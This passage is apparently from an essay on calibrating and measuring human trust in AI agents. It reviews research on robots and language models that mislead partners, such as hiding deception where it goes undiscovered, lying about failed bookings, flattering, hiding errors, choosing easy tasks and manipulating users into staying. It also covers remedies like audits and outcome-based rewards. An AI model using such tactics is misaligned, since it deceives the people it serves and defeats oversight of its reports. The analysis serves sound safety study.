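| Use their own judgement | The opposite | −878 (0.48) | −877 (0.48) |

When people do the opposite, the bonus lowers the team's reward by 65 points and leaves trust somewhat higher. When the planner wrongly assumes this, its bad advice does harm, and the bonus raises the reward by 46 points. If the planner instead assumes that people use their own judgement, misleading them cannot increase its expected reward, so the bonus hardly changes the results. The bonus also has little effect on the reward when trust starts high, lowering it only from −798 to −801 in the first case with a starting trust of 0.67.

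A designer who doesn't know how distrustful people behave can use the same table to choose which behaviour to assume. Without the bonus, assuming that they do the opposite, rather than use their own judgement, gains 110 points if it is true and loses 98 if it is false. The planner should therefore assume that distrustful people use their own judgement unless at least about 47% of them do the opposite. Guo and colleagues support the reverse psychology model with research on how people deal with other people, who may not behave the same way towards a robot.

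The name of the bonus is also misleading, because the robot earns it when its recommendation matches what is at the site. The bonus starts at about 30 points and shrinks to almost nothing by the last site. Correct advice always raises trust in this simulation, so rewarding correct advice also rewards gaining trust. In an office, a correction can be right and still make Ana trust the agent less. The simulation supports rewarding an agent for being right, which is different from rewarding it for how much people say they trust it or training a language model on people's approval.

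A reward that does count trust can make successful deception less common in one situation and more common in another. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated the card game Cheat, with a robot that knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises its partner whether to challenge. When the reward covered only the team's performance, the robot learned to give distrustful partners the reverse of the right advice. This trick worked 3,484 times when the opponent was cheating and 454 times when the opponent was honest. Yu and colleagues then added the partner's trust to the reward whenever that trust was low. The count fell to 192 when the opponent was cheating but rose to 1,468 when the opponent was honest.

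The robot had shifted most of its deception to situations where the partner would not discover it. When the opponent is cheating, a successful trick leads the partner to challenge, turn over the cards and see that the robot was wrong. When the opponent is honest, the trick stops the partner from challenging, so the cards stay face down. Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and performance. But the simulated partner judged the opponent correctly only 63% of the time, compared with 74% under the original reward and 61% when the robot gave random advice.

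Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, found a way to limit what a trust bonus can cost the task. They choose a function Φ that scores each state of trust, and set the bonus in each round to

bonus = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Over N rounds, with later bonuses discounted by γ, the middle terms cancel and the bonuses sum to γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). An agent therefore can't collect extra bonus by losing trust and winning it back. If the designer keeps the possible final values of Φ within γ⁻ᴺε of each other, the bonus can reduce the expected task reward by at most ε.

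In a simulation of the same search mission, a larger ε led the robot to give honest advice in more situations. It also made starting with a distrustful person more valuable than starting with a trusting one, because the formula subtracts the score of the first state, so the robot can earn a larger bonus when its partner starts with little trust. In the version Guo and colleagues simulated, Φ rises only with α, the Beta model's total of good experience, so this bonus too depends on how often the advice is correct.

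### Robots that take advantage of trust

In the search mission, the robot misled people even though both wanted a quick and safe search. A robot whose goal differs from its partner's has a further reason to mislead. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies people who try to infer a robot's goal from its actions. The paper uses "trust" narrowly, to mean a person's assumption that the robot is not acting in order to influence them.

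In one example, a robot and a person set a table in two turns. Only one of them can carry plates in each turn, up to two plates at a time. Both get a point for every plate on the table, but carrying n plates in a turn takes 0.2n² points off the robot's score or 0.25n² off the person's. If the robot carries two plates in both turns, it scores 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the person scores 4.

The robot does better by carrying one plate and then stopping. The trusting person infers that carrying plates is a great effort for the robot and carries two. With three plates on the table, the robot scores 2.8, a gain of 0.4, and the person scores 2, a loss of 2. A person who considers that the robot might be misleading them, and who already expects carrying to be easy for it, is not fooled, so the robot carries all four plates. But a wary person with no idea how hard the robot finds carrying still ends up doing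 the second turn.

Misleading actions can also help the partner. In a simulation of pushing a table, the robot first pulled it the wrong way to convince the person to take over, and both did better on their objectives than when the robot acted straightforwardly. Losey and Sadigh also had ten volunteers balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that earned reward both for keeping the person involved and for keeping the pendulum upright. When the robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start, people did more of the work, but the pendulum stayed upright for less time.

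The volunteers did not realise what was happening. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright averaged 3.5, compared with 5.6 for a robot that always helped. Yet they were about as confident that they understood this robot as they were that they understood the helpful one. Losey and Sadigh suggest using such behaviour in rehabilitation, where too much help slows a patient's recovery. A therapist could get the patient's consent in advance, which would remove much of the objection.

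### Three aims for the partner's trust

A designer who includes trust in the agent's goals must decide what level to aim for. The agent could raise trust as far as possible, match trust to its own actual reliability, or keep trust high enough for the task. Webb and Hunt call the last aim "trust satisficing", where satisficing means settling for what is good enough.

Suppose the agent gets 80% of euro reconciliations right. Ana can do one herself in 20 minutes. As before, checking the agent's work takes her 10 minutes, and she loses two hours to an error she misses. Correcting an error she finds takes another 20 minutes. Her trust here is the probability she assigns to the agent's reconciliation being right, so trust and reliability are on the same scale.

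If Ana tries to save time, she will do the job herself when her trust is below 0.5, let the agent do it and check the result when her trust is between 0.5 and 0.9, and skip the check when it is above 0.9. Because the agent is right 80% of the time, these choices actually take her 20, 14 and 24 minutes on average. The table shows the time she spends under each aim for three levels of starting trust, assuming the agent can change her trust as it intends.

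| Ana's trust at the start | Leave it alone | Raise it as far as possible | Match it to 0.80 | Keep it above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 14 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 24 | 14 | 24 |

If the agent raises her trust as far as possible, she spends more time than if she had done every reconciliation herself. Maximizing trust works only when the agent is accurate enough to go unchecked, which in this example means being right more than 90% of the time.

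Matching gives the best result in every row, but the agent sometimes changes Ana's trust without changing what she does. In the second row, it persuades her to raise her trust from 0.60 to 0.80, but she checks exactly as before. Guo and colleagues' 2023 method can express matching as a bonus for moving trust closer to a target, though they simulated only a bonus for raising trust.

Keeping trust above a minimum avoids the wasted persuasion but doesn't prevent overtrust, as the last row shows. Webb and Hunt's proposal addresses this by also reducing trust when a robot's abilities are poorly suited to the task. For Ana, keeping trust anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9 would take 14 minutes in every row and require the least interference.

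Those limits depend on the job. If a missed error wasted four hours instead of two, Ana would skip the check only when her trust was above about 0.95. Someone has to estimate these times and revise them as the work changes, and an agent that sets its own limits could choose ones that suit it.

### Lowering trust, or lowering the trust required

An agent can honestly lower its partner's trust by giving them reasons for doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. In each of 30 problems, the person gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

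In one experiment, people answered the science questions with help from Llama 3.1, a language model. The assistant added a reason why its answer might be wrong when a person's trust was above 8, and a reason why it might be right when trust was below 5. Among the cases where the person had first disagreed with the model, the reasons for doubt cut the acceptance of wrong advice at high trust from 56% to 42%, and the supporting reasons cut the rejection of correct advice at low trust from 65% to 44%. Across both kinds of case, people's final answers were right 68% of the time, up from 58%.

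In earlier experiments with a simulated assistant, showing such explanations only when trust was very high or low generally helped more than showing them every time. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance. Telling people with low trust that the AI was thinking, when it was doing no extra thinking, did not help.

The method has two weaknesses. First, it used trust ratings that people gave after every question, and the best estimate of trust from the interaction record correlated with those ratings at only 0.51. Second, it responded to trust regardless of whether the AI deserved it. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may not be a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

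Changing the agent's autonomy can make trust matter less. If the software lets the agent prepare a euro reconciliation but not post it until Ana has checked it, the figure in the last row of the table falls from 24 minutes to 14, even if her trust stays at 0.95. This works only if she checks the reconciliation properly, and she may click "approve" after a glance, as she already does with the sterling accounts.

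Webb and Hunt build this into a plan that a rescue team would agree on before a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building could act alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would hand control to a person. They argue that a person should make some decisions, such as whether to abandon a surveillance task to help a civilian escape, because these require more trust than a robot can or should have. They have not tested the whole framework. Handing over control also has a drawback, because the person may be busiest when the robot needs help.

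### Knowing one's own reliability

Matching trust to reliability fails if the agent's estimate of its own reliability is wrong. If Ana's agent estimated that it got 95% of euro reconciliations right, it would try to raise her trust from 0.80 to 0.95. She would stop checking, and the work would take her 24 minutes on average instead of 14, but the agent would still record the calibration as successful.

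Language models often overestimate the chance that their work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then asked another copy of each model to review the finished work and estimate its chance of success. The average estimate from GPT-5.2 Codex was 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

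For GPT-5.2 Codex, rescaling the estimates to fit the actual results almost eliminated the calibration error. But there was only a 58% chance that a successful task had received a higher estimate than a failed one, compared with 50% for guessing. The rescaled estimates would therefore give most tasks about a 35% chance of success, which is right on average but gives a partner little help in deciding which tasks to check.

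Newer models still misjudge themselves, though not all in the same direction. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 audit of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model gave itself, on average, a 62% chance of resolving each of 87 mathematical conjectures and resolved nine. *rTaste* (2026) reports that when models forecast the results of experiments they had designed, GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were too high and Claude Opus 5.5's were too low. An agent that underrates itself would dampen trust it deserves.

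Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that some models became less overconfident after failing and made much better decisions, while others did not. A second opinion may help. In *rTaste*, a model that read only a short description of each experiment forecast the result about as well as the agent that designed the experiment, and the average of six such forecasts was more accurate.

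Ana's agent could instead rely on its record of checked reconciliations, but that record takes time to build. If 16 of 20 were right, a 95% range for its reliability is about 0.58 to 0.92, which is too wide to tell whether she should check the next one. If 80 of 100 were right, the range is about 0.71 to 0.87, and she clearly should check it. At one reconciliation a week, collecting 100 results would take nearly two years, and a software update could make the early ones irrelevant.

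## When an agent raises measured trust and serves people worse

An agent that overestimates its own reliability misleads Ana by accident. If its developer rewards it for how much she seems to trust it, it also has an incentive to mislead her. Good service raises measured trust, but so do some things that leave the partner worse off.

### How the measure and the benefit come apart

Let M be the trust measure and B the benefit to the partner. For an action a, a simple model of a rating is

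M(a) = 4 + kB(a) + G(a)

M is the partner's rating from 1 to 7, and 4 is the rating for a reply that neither helps nor pleases. B is the number of hours the action saves her. The weight k is the number of points she adds per hour saved, and it depends on how much of the benefit she can see when she gives the rating. G is the effect of everything else, such as tone.

Suppose Ana asks whether her cash-flow plan is ready to send to the bank, and the agent notices that the plan leaves out a tax payment. Telling her would irritate her now but save three hours of rework later. The table uses a k of 0.5.

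| Action | B | 0.5B | G | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the missing payment | 3 | 1.5 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Praise the plan | 0 | 0 | +1 | 5.0 |

An agent that maximises M praises the plan, and Ana loses three hours as a result. It will choose the worse of two actions whenever the gain in G is greater than k times the benefit lost. Here the gain is 2, and k times the benefit lost is 1.5. If k were above two-thirds, pointing out the payment would earn the higher rating. If Ana could see none of the benefit, k would be 0 and the rating would depend only on tone.

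A measure that has worked well can still fail in this way. Ana's ratings may have tracked the benefit closely for a year because the agent's tone hardly varied. Once training rewards high ratings, the tone will start to vary, and the old correlation will be a poor guide.

Raising G can be harmless in itself, as when the agent greets Ana more warmly before giving the same correct answer. But if the greeting raises her trust so far that she stops checking the euro reconciliations, which the agent gets right 80% of the time, each one will take her 24 minutes on average instead of 14. An agent can also lower G and serve people better, as the simulated robot did when it dropped bottles to lower a person's trust and so protect a wine glass.

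### Six ways to raise the measure

| What the agent does | Why the measure rises | What the partner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters | Praise is pleasant | A warning about weak work |
| Hides an error | The job looks like a success | The chance to fix it cheaply |
| Chooses easy tasks | Its success rate goes up | Help with the hard tasks |
| Avoids a refusal it ought to make | Refusals annoy people | Protection from a bad decision |
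| Apologises well but corrects nothing | Apologies can restore ratings | Time, when the error recurs |
| Fosters dependence | The partner uses it more | Skill, including the skill to check it |

Choosing easy tasks is the hardest of these to spot, because every entry in the agent's log can be true. Suppose the agent gets 98% of sterling reconciliations right and 80% of euro ones, and Ana has equal numbers of each. If it does them all, its success rate is 89%, and her trust settles at 0.80 in the Beta model with weights of 10 and 20. If it finds reasons to leave her the euro ones, its success rate is 98% and her trust settles at 0.96. But each euro account then takes her 20 minutes, while checking and correcting the agent's version would take 14.

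All of this can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because training makes replies with a high M more common regardless of why M is high.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns from its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. In each round, it talked with users simulated by other language models and received the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

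In one setting, the agent tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the agent mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In other settings, it encouraged drug use or theft when users wanted to hear that these were fine.

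The agent also learned to treat users differently. In one version of the therapy-like conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The trained model gave it to those users and gave proper advice to almost everyone else, using cues about each user's character in the conversation's background information. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can't exploit an individual annotator's weaknesses. An agent that has recorded Ana's reactions for two years has a good deal of information about her weaknesses.

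The experiment shows that models can learn these tactics in training when feedback rewards them. It can't show how often real feedback does, because the researchers designed the users' reactions and call one of their settings unrealistic. The models were also small by today's standards, although larger ones of up to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems.

A milder case occurred in a real product, ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and withdrew the update within days. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward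 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to launch the update. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so the cause of the sycophancy is uncertain. Still, the case shows that a developer can select for approval without including it in the reward, by releasing whichever version people like best.

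### Agreement, warmth and stated trust

Neither case measured users' trust, but *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did, in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each spent eight turns discussing a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Compared with those whose chatbot criticised them, people whose chatbot endorsed them gave ratings about 25% higher for how right they had been and about 10% lower for how willing they were to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot 8–9% more, rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

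In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. Those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their letters to the other person, compared with 50% for those who read a flattering one. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person less, which may explain their effect.

People may have trusted the flattering chatbot more because it flattered them, or the critical one less because it was harsh. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", as they explain in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper. They had no neutral chatbot to compare the two with. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some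 of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

Stated trust was also a poor guide to how much a reply influenced people. In one of the experiments, some people were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply changed their judgement of the dispute just as much. An agent that recorded only Ana's stated trust could therefore underestimate how much its advice affects her.

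Cheng and colleagues also tested how often 11 widely used models flatter people without being told to. When the online community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time on average. They endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent. The tests ran from March to August 2025 and the newest model was GPT-5, so the rates may not hold for the models people use now.

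People easily confuse warmth with flattery. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content, and trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies. They then compared each warm model's answers with its original's on factual questions, including medical ones.

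The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better, so training alone did not cause the extra errors. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that instructing two of the models to be warm, instead of training them, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

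Making an agent warmer may add little trust, even if its designer is willing to accept some loss of accuracy in exchange. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half the replies had a friendly, human-like style and half a neutral one. Style made little difference to trust, but content made a clear one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results only tentatively suggest that a designer should be wary of any training that makes an agent warmer, but need not make the agent cold to avoid flattery.

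### Longer conversations and less confidence

Some developers measure how long people stay instead of asking what they think. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, respond when a user says goodbye. They sent 200 farewells to each of six apps after a short automated chat. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret, and the rate varied by app from 13.5% to 59%. The sixth app, which focuses on mental wellness, never did this.

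They then had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people on average stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Other tactics, such as pleading or pretending to grab the person's arm, also kept people longer.

Curiosity explained why people carried on when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Anger led people to write more but did not explain the extra time they spent, and many kept replying out of politeness. In a sample of people who sent at least one more message, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. Engagement rose while trust probably fell, so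 an agent that took longer conversations as a sign of trust would have been wrong.

Dependence can also grow while people are pleased with the help. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new request, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone. With each turn, trust rose by 0.11 points on average and confidence fell by 0.12. People averaged between four and five turns, so each rating moved by about half a point in a typical session.

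People varied widely around the averages. Trust was stable for 76%, and most people whose trust rose had started with little. Confidence fell by at least two points for 27% and rose by at least two for 4%. People who lost confidence asked the model to edit their text more often than people whose confidence was steady, and their essays contained more of its wording. People whose confidence dipped and then recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence did not recover.

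People who trusted the model more lost less confidence in themselves, so the results don't support the conclusion that trusting it made people doubt themselves. Everyone had access to the model, so some of the loss may have come from struggling with a timed essay. Nobody tested whether people had become worse at writing. But the study does show that a rising trust score can hide a change that the partner might mind. Leila, who wanted to learn to write her own script, would want to know if her confidence was falling, even if she was happy with the agent's scripts.

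Longer use of sycophantic AI may also affect people's relationships with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of the three-week study, people were nearly as likely to go to a sycophantic AI for personal advice as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

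### From these measures to accumulated trust

Most of these studies measured something other than accumulated trust, over minutes or weeks instead of months or years.

| Study | What it measured | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated approval | One or two exchanges |
| Cheng and colleagues | Stated trust and intention to return | One reply or one conversation |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Time and messages after a goodbye | Up to ten minutes |
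| Park and colleagues | Stated trust after each turn | Up to 30 minutes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Preferences and where people seek advice | Up to three weeks |

Approval of one reply is the weakest measure of accumulated trust, since Ana can like an answer without being willing to rely on the next one. Engagement is only slightly better. Stated trust is the best of the three, but after one conversation it is mostly a first impression. People in the flattery experiments had not yet spoken to the other person in the dispute, so they could not yet tell whether the chatbot's advice was good.

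The results therefore don't show that flattery would still raise Ana's trust after a year, but they apply much more directly to an agent's measure of her trust. If the agent asks Ana for a rating after each task, it collects the same kind of quick judgement as these studies did, and adding up 500 ratings does not remove an error they all share. A designer who treats the total as "accumulated trust" will reward whatever raises the individual ratings.

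### Whether people notice in the end

There is a reasonable case that the problem corrects itself. If Ana sends the bank a plan that the agent praised and the bank rejects it, she will trust the agent's praise less next time. In the drone experiment, where people learned after every alert whether it had been right, most people's trust settled with experience. ChatGPT's sycophantic update also provides some support. A small group of users liked it in testing, but within two days of its full release, early usage and user feedback had helped convince OpenAI that something was wrong. An agent that cared about Ana's trust over ten years might then have the same interests as one that cared about serving her.

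This works when the results of the agent's work appear soon, Ana can tell that the agent caused them, and she is free to use the agent less. The agent's training must also take later outcomes into account.

Hidden errors break the first of these conditions. Suppose the agent finds a mistake in a reconciliation that Ana has already approved. Fixing it today would take her 20 minutes, while leaving it would take up two hours of her time at the end of the year. The agent's rating falls by one point if it admits the mistake and by five if Ana finds out that it hid the mistake. An agent that maximises its expected rating will therefore hide the mistake if the chance of discovery is below one in five. Ana then loses 100 minutes, whether or not she traces the problem to the agent.

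Delayed discovery gives the agent more reason to hide a mistake. If its training discounts later ratings by 10% a month, a five-point loss a year from now counts as only 1.4 points today. The agent will then hide the mistake unless the chance of discovery is above about 71%. Two years of high ratings could therefore mean that the agent made few mistakes or that it hid them well.

Some harms also go undiscovered. Someone who doesn't apologise to a friend may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship, and someone who finds other people less satisfying may not connect this with a chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people often described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest. In the three-week study, the longest test here, participants moved towards the sycophantic AI. Three weeks is short compared with a working relationship, but the result shows that the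 correction isn't always quick.

Dependence could weaken the correction further. If Ana stops doing reconciliations, she may lose the practice she needs to recognise a wrong one, and her trust would then become less accurate the longer she worked with the agent. No study here has tested this.

### Rewarding outcomes and auditing errors

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for B and leave M out of the reward. For Ana, B could include the time she spends on each account and the number of errors that remain at the end of the year. Trust would then be a diagnostic. If her trust rises while the error rate in audited work stays the same, someone should find out why. If her trust falls after the agent has corrected her or refused a request, the agent may have done nothing wrong.

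Outcome measures also have gaps. A reward for saving time would favour writing Leila's script for her, because it would not measure whether she learned what she wanted to. Trust can also become a target again when it is used as a diagnostic. If a developer trains ten versions of an agent on outcomes alone and releases the one that people trust most, the developer has still selected for whatever raises trust. The release decision therefore needs separate evidence of benefit. Where trust has to be part of the goal, aiming only for enough trust for the task would at least remove the reward for pushing it higher.

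Ratings would be more informative if people gave them later. Once the bank has replied, Ana knows what the missing tax payment would have cost her, so k might rise from 0.5 to 1. She would then rate pointing out the payment 6 and praising the plan still 5, even if she remembered the tone just as clearly. Later ratings would also reflect the false claim of a successful booking, since the traveller would have no ticket.

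With this remedy, the agent would get fewer ratings, and Ana might not remember which advice led to which result. It would also do nothing about errors she never discovers. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when bad advice eventually disappoints people. It would not help much if they remain satisfied with an AI that is making other parts of their lives worse, so rewarding long-term satisfaction is not the same as rewarding long-term benefit.

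Audits can catch errors that ratings miss. Someone would check a random sample of the work Ana has already approved, including the agent's record of what its tools returned. In the example of the hidden mistake, suppose Ana has a 10% chance of finding it herself, and that any discovery comes quickly. Auditing one job in eight would raise the total chance of discovery to about 21%, just enough to make honesty the better policy for an agent that maximises its rating. At ten minutes per check, this would add little more than a minute to the average job.

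Estimating how many errors have gone unnoticed takes more work. If 2% of approved jobs contain an unnoticed error, an audit of 20 jobs has only a 33% chance of finding any, and it takes about 149 jobs to reach 95%. It makes sense to audit more jobs where a missed error would do serious harm.

A language model could do some of the auditing, but it may miss some kinds of harm. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from an agent's training data, even if users had approved of them. This stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but the agent then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Adding ordinary safety examples did not solve the problem either, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

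Standard tests can miss the same problems. The models that Williams and colleagues had trained to manipulate users often scored no worse than before on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not change. The warm models mostly kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Both studies found the failures by testing the models with the kinds of users and messages that triggered them.

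Written rules have the same weakness if nobody tests whether a model follows them. OpenAI says that its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company was already using it to shape its models when it released the flattering update, and it acknowledges that stating its goals is not enough. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users like the new version. Other aims can conflict with such a rule. Ibrahim and colleagues note in their study of warmth that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic builds models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users.

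A useful way to test an agent that remembers its partners would be to ask it the same question many times, changing only its record of the partner. One record might show that Ana welcomes criticism, and another that she gives low ratings whenever the agent corrects her. The agent could reasonably word its answers differently, but it should tell her in both cases that a tax payment is missing.
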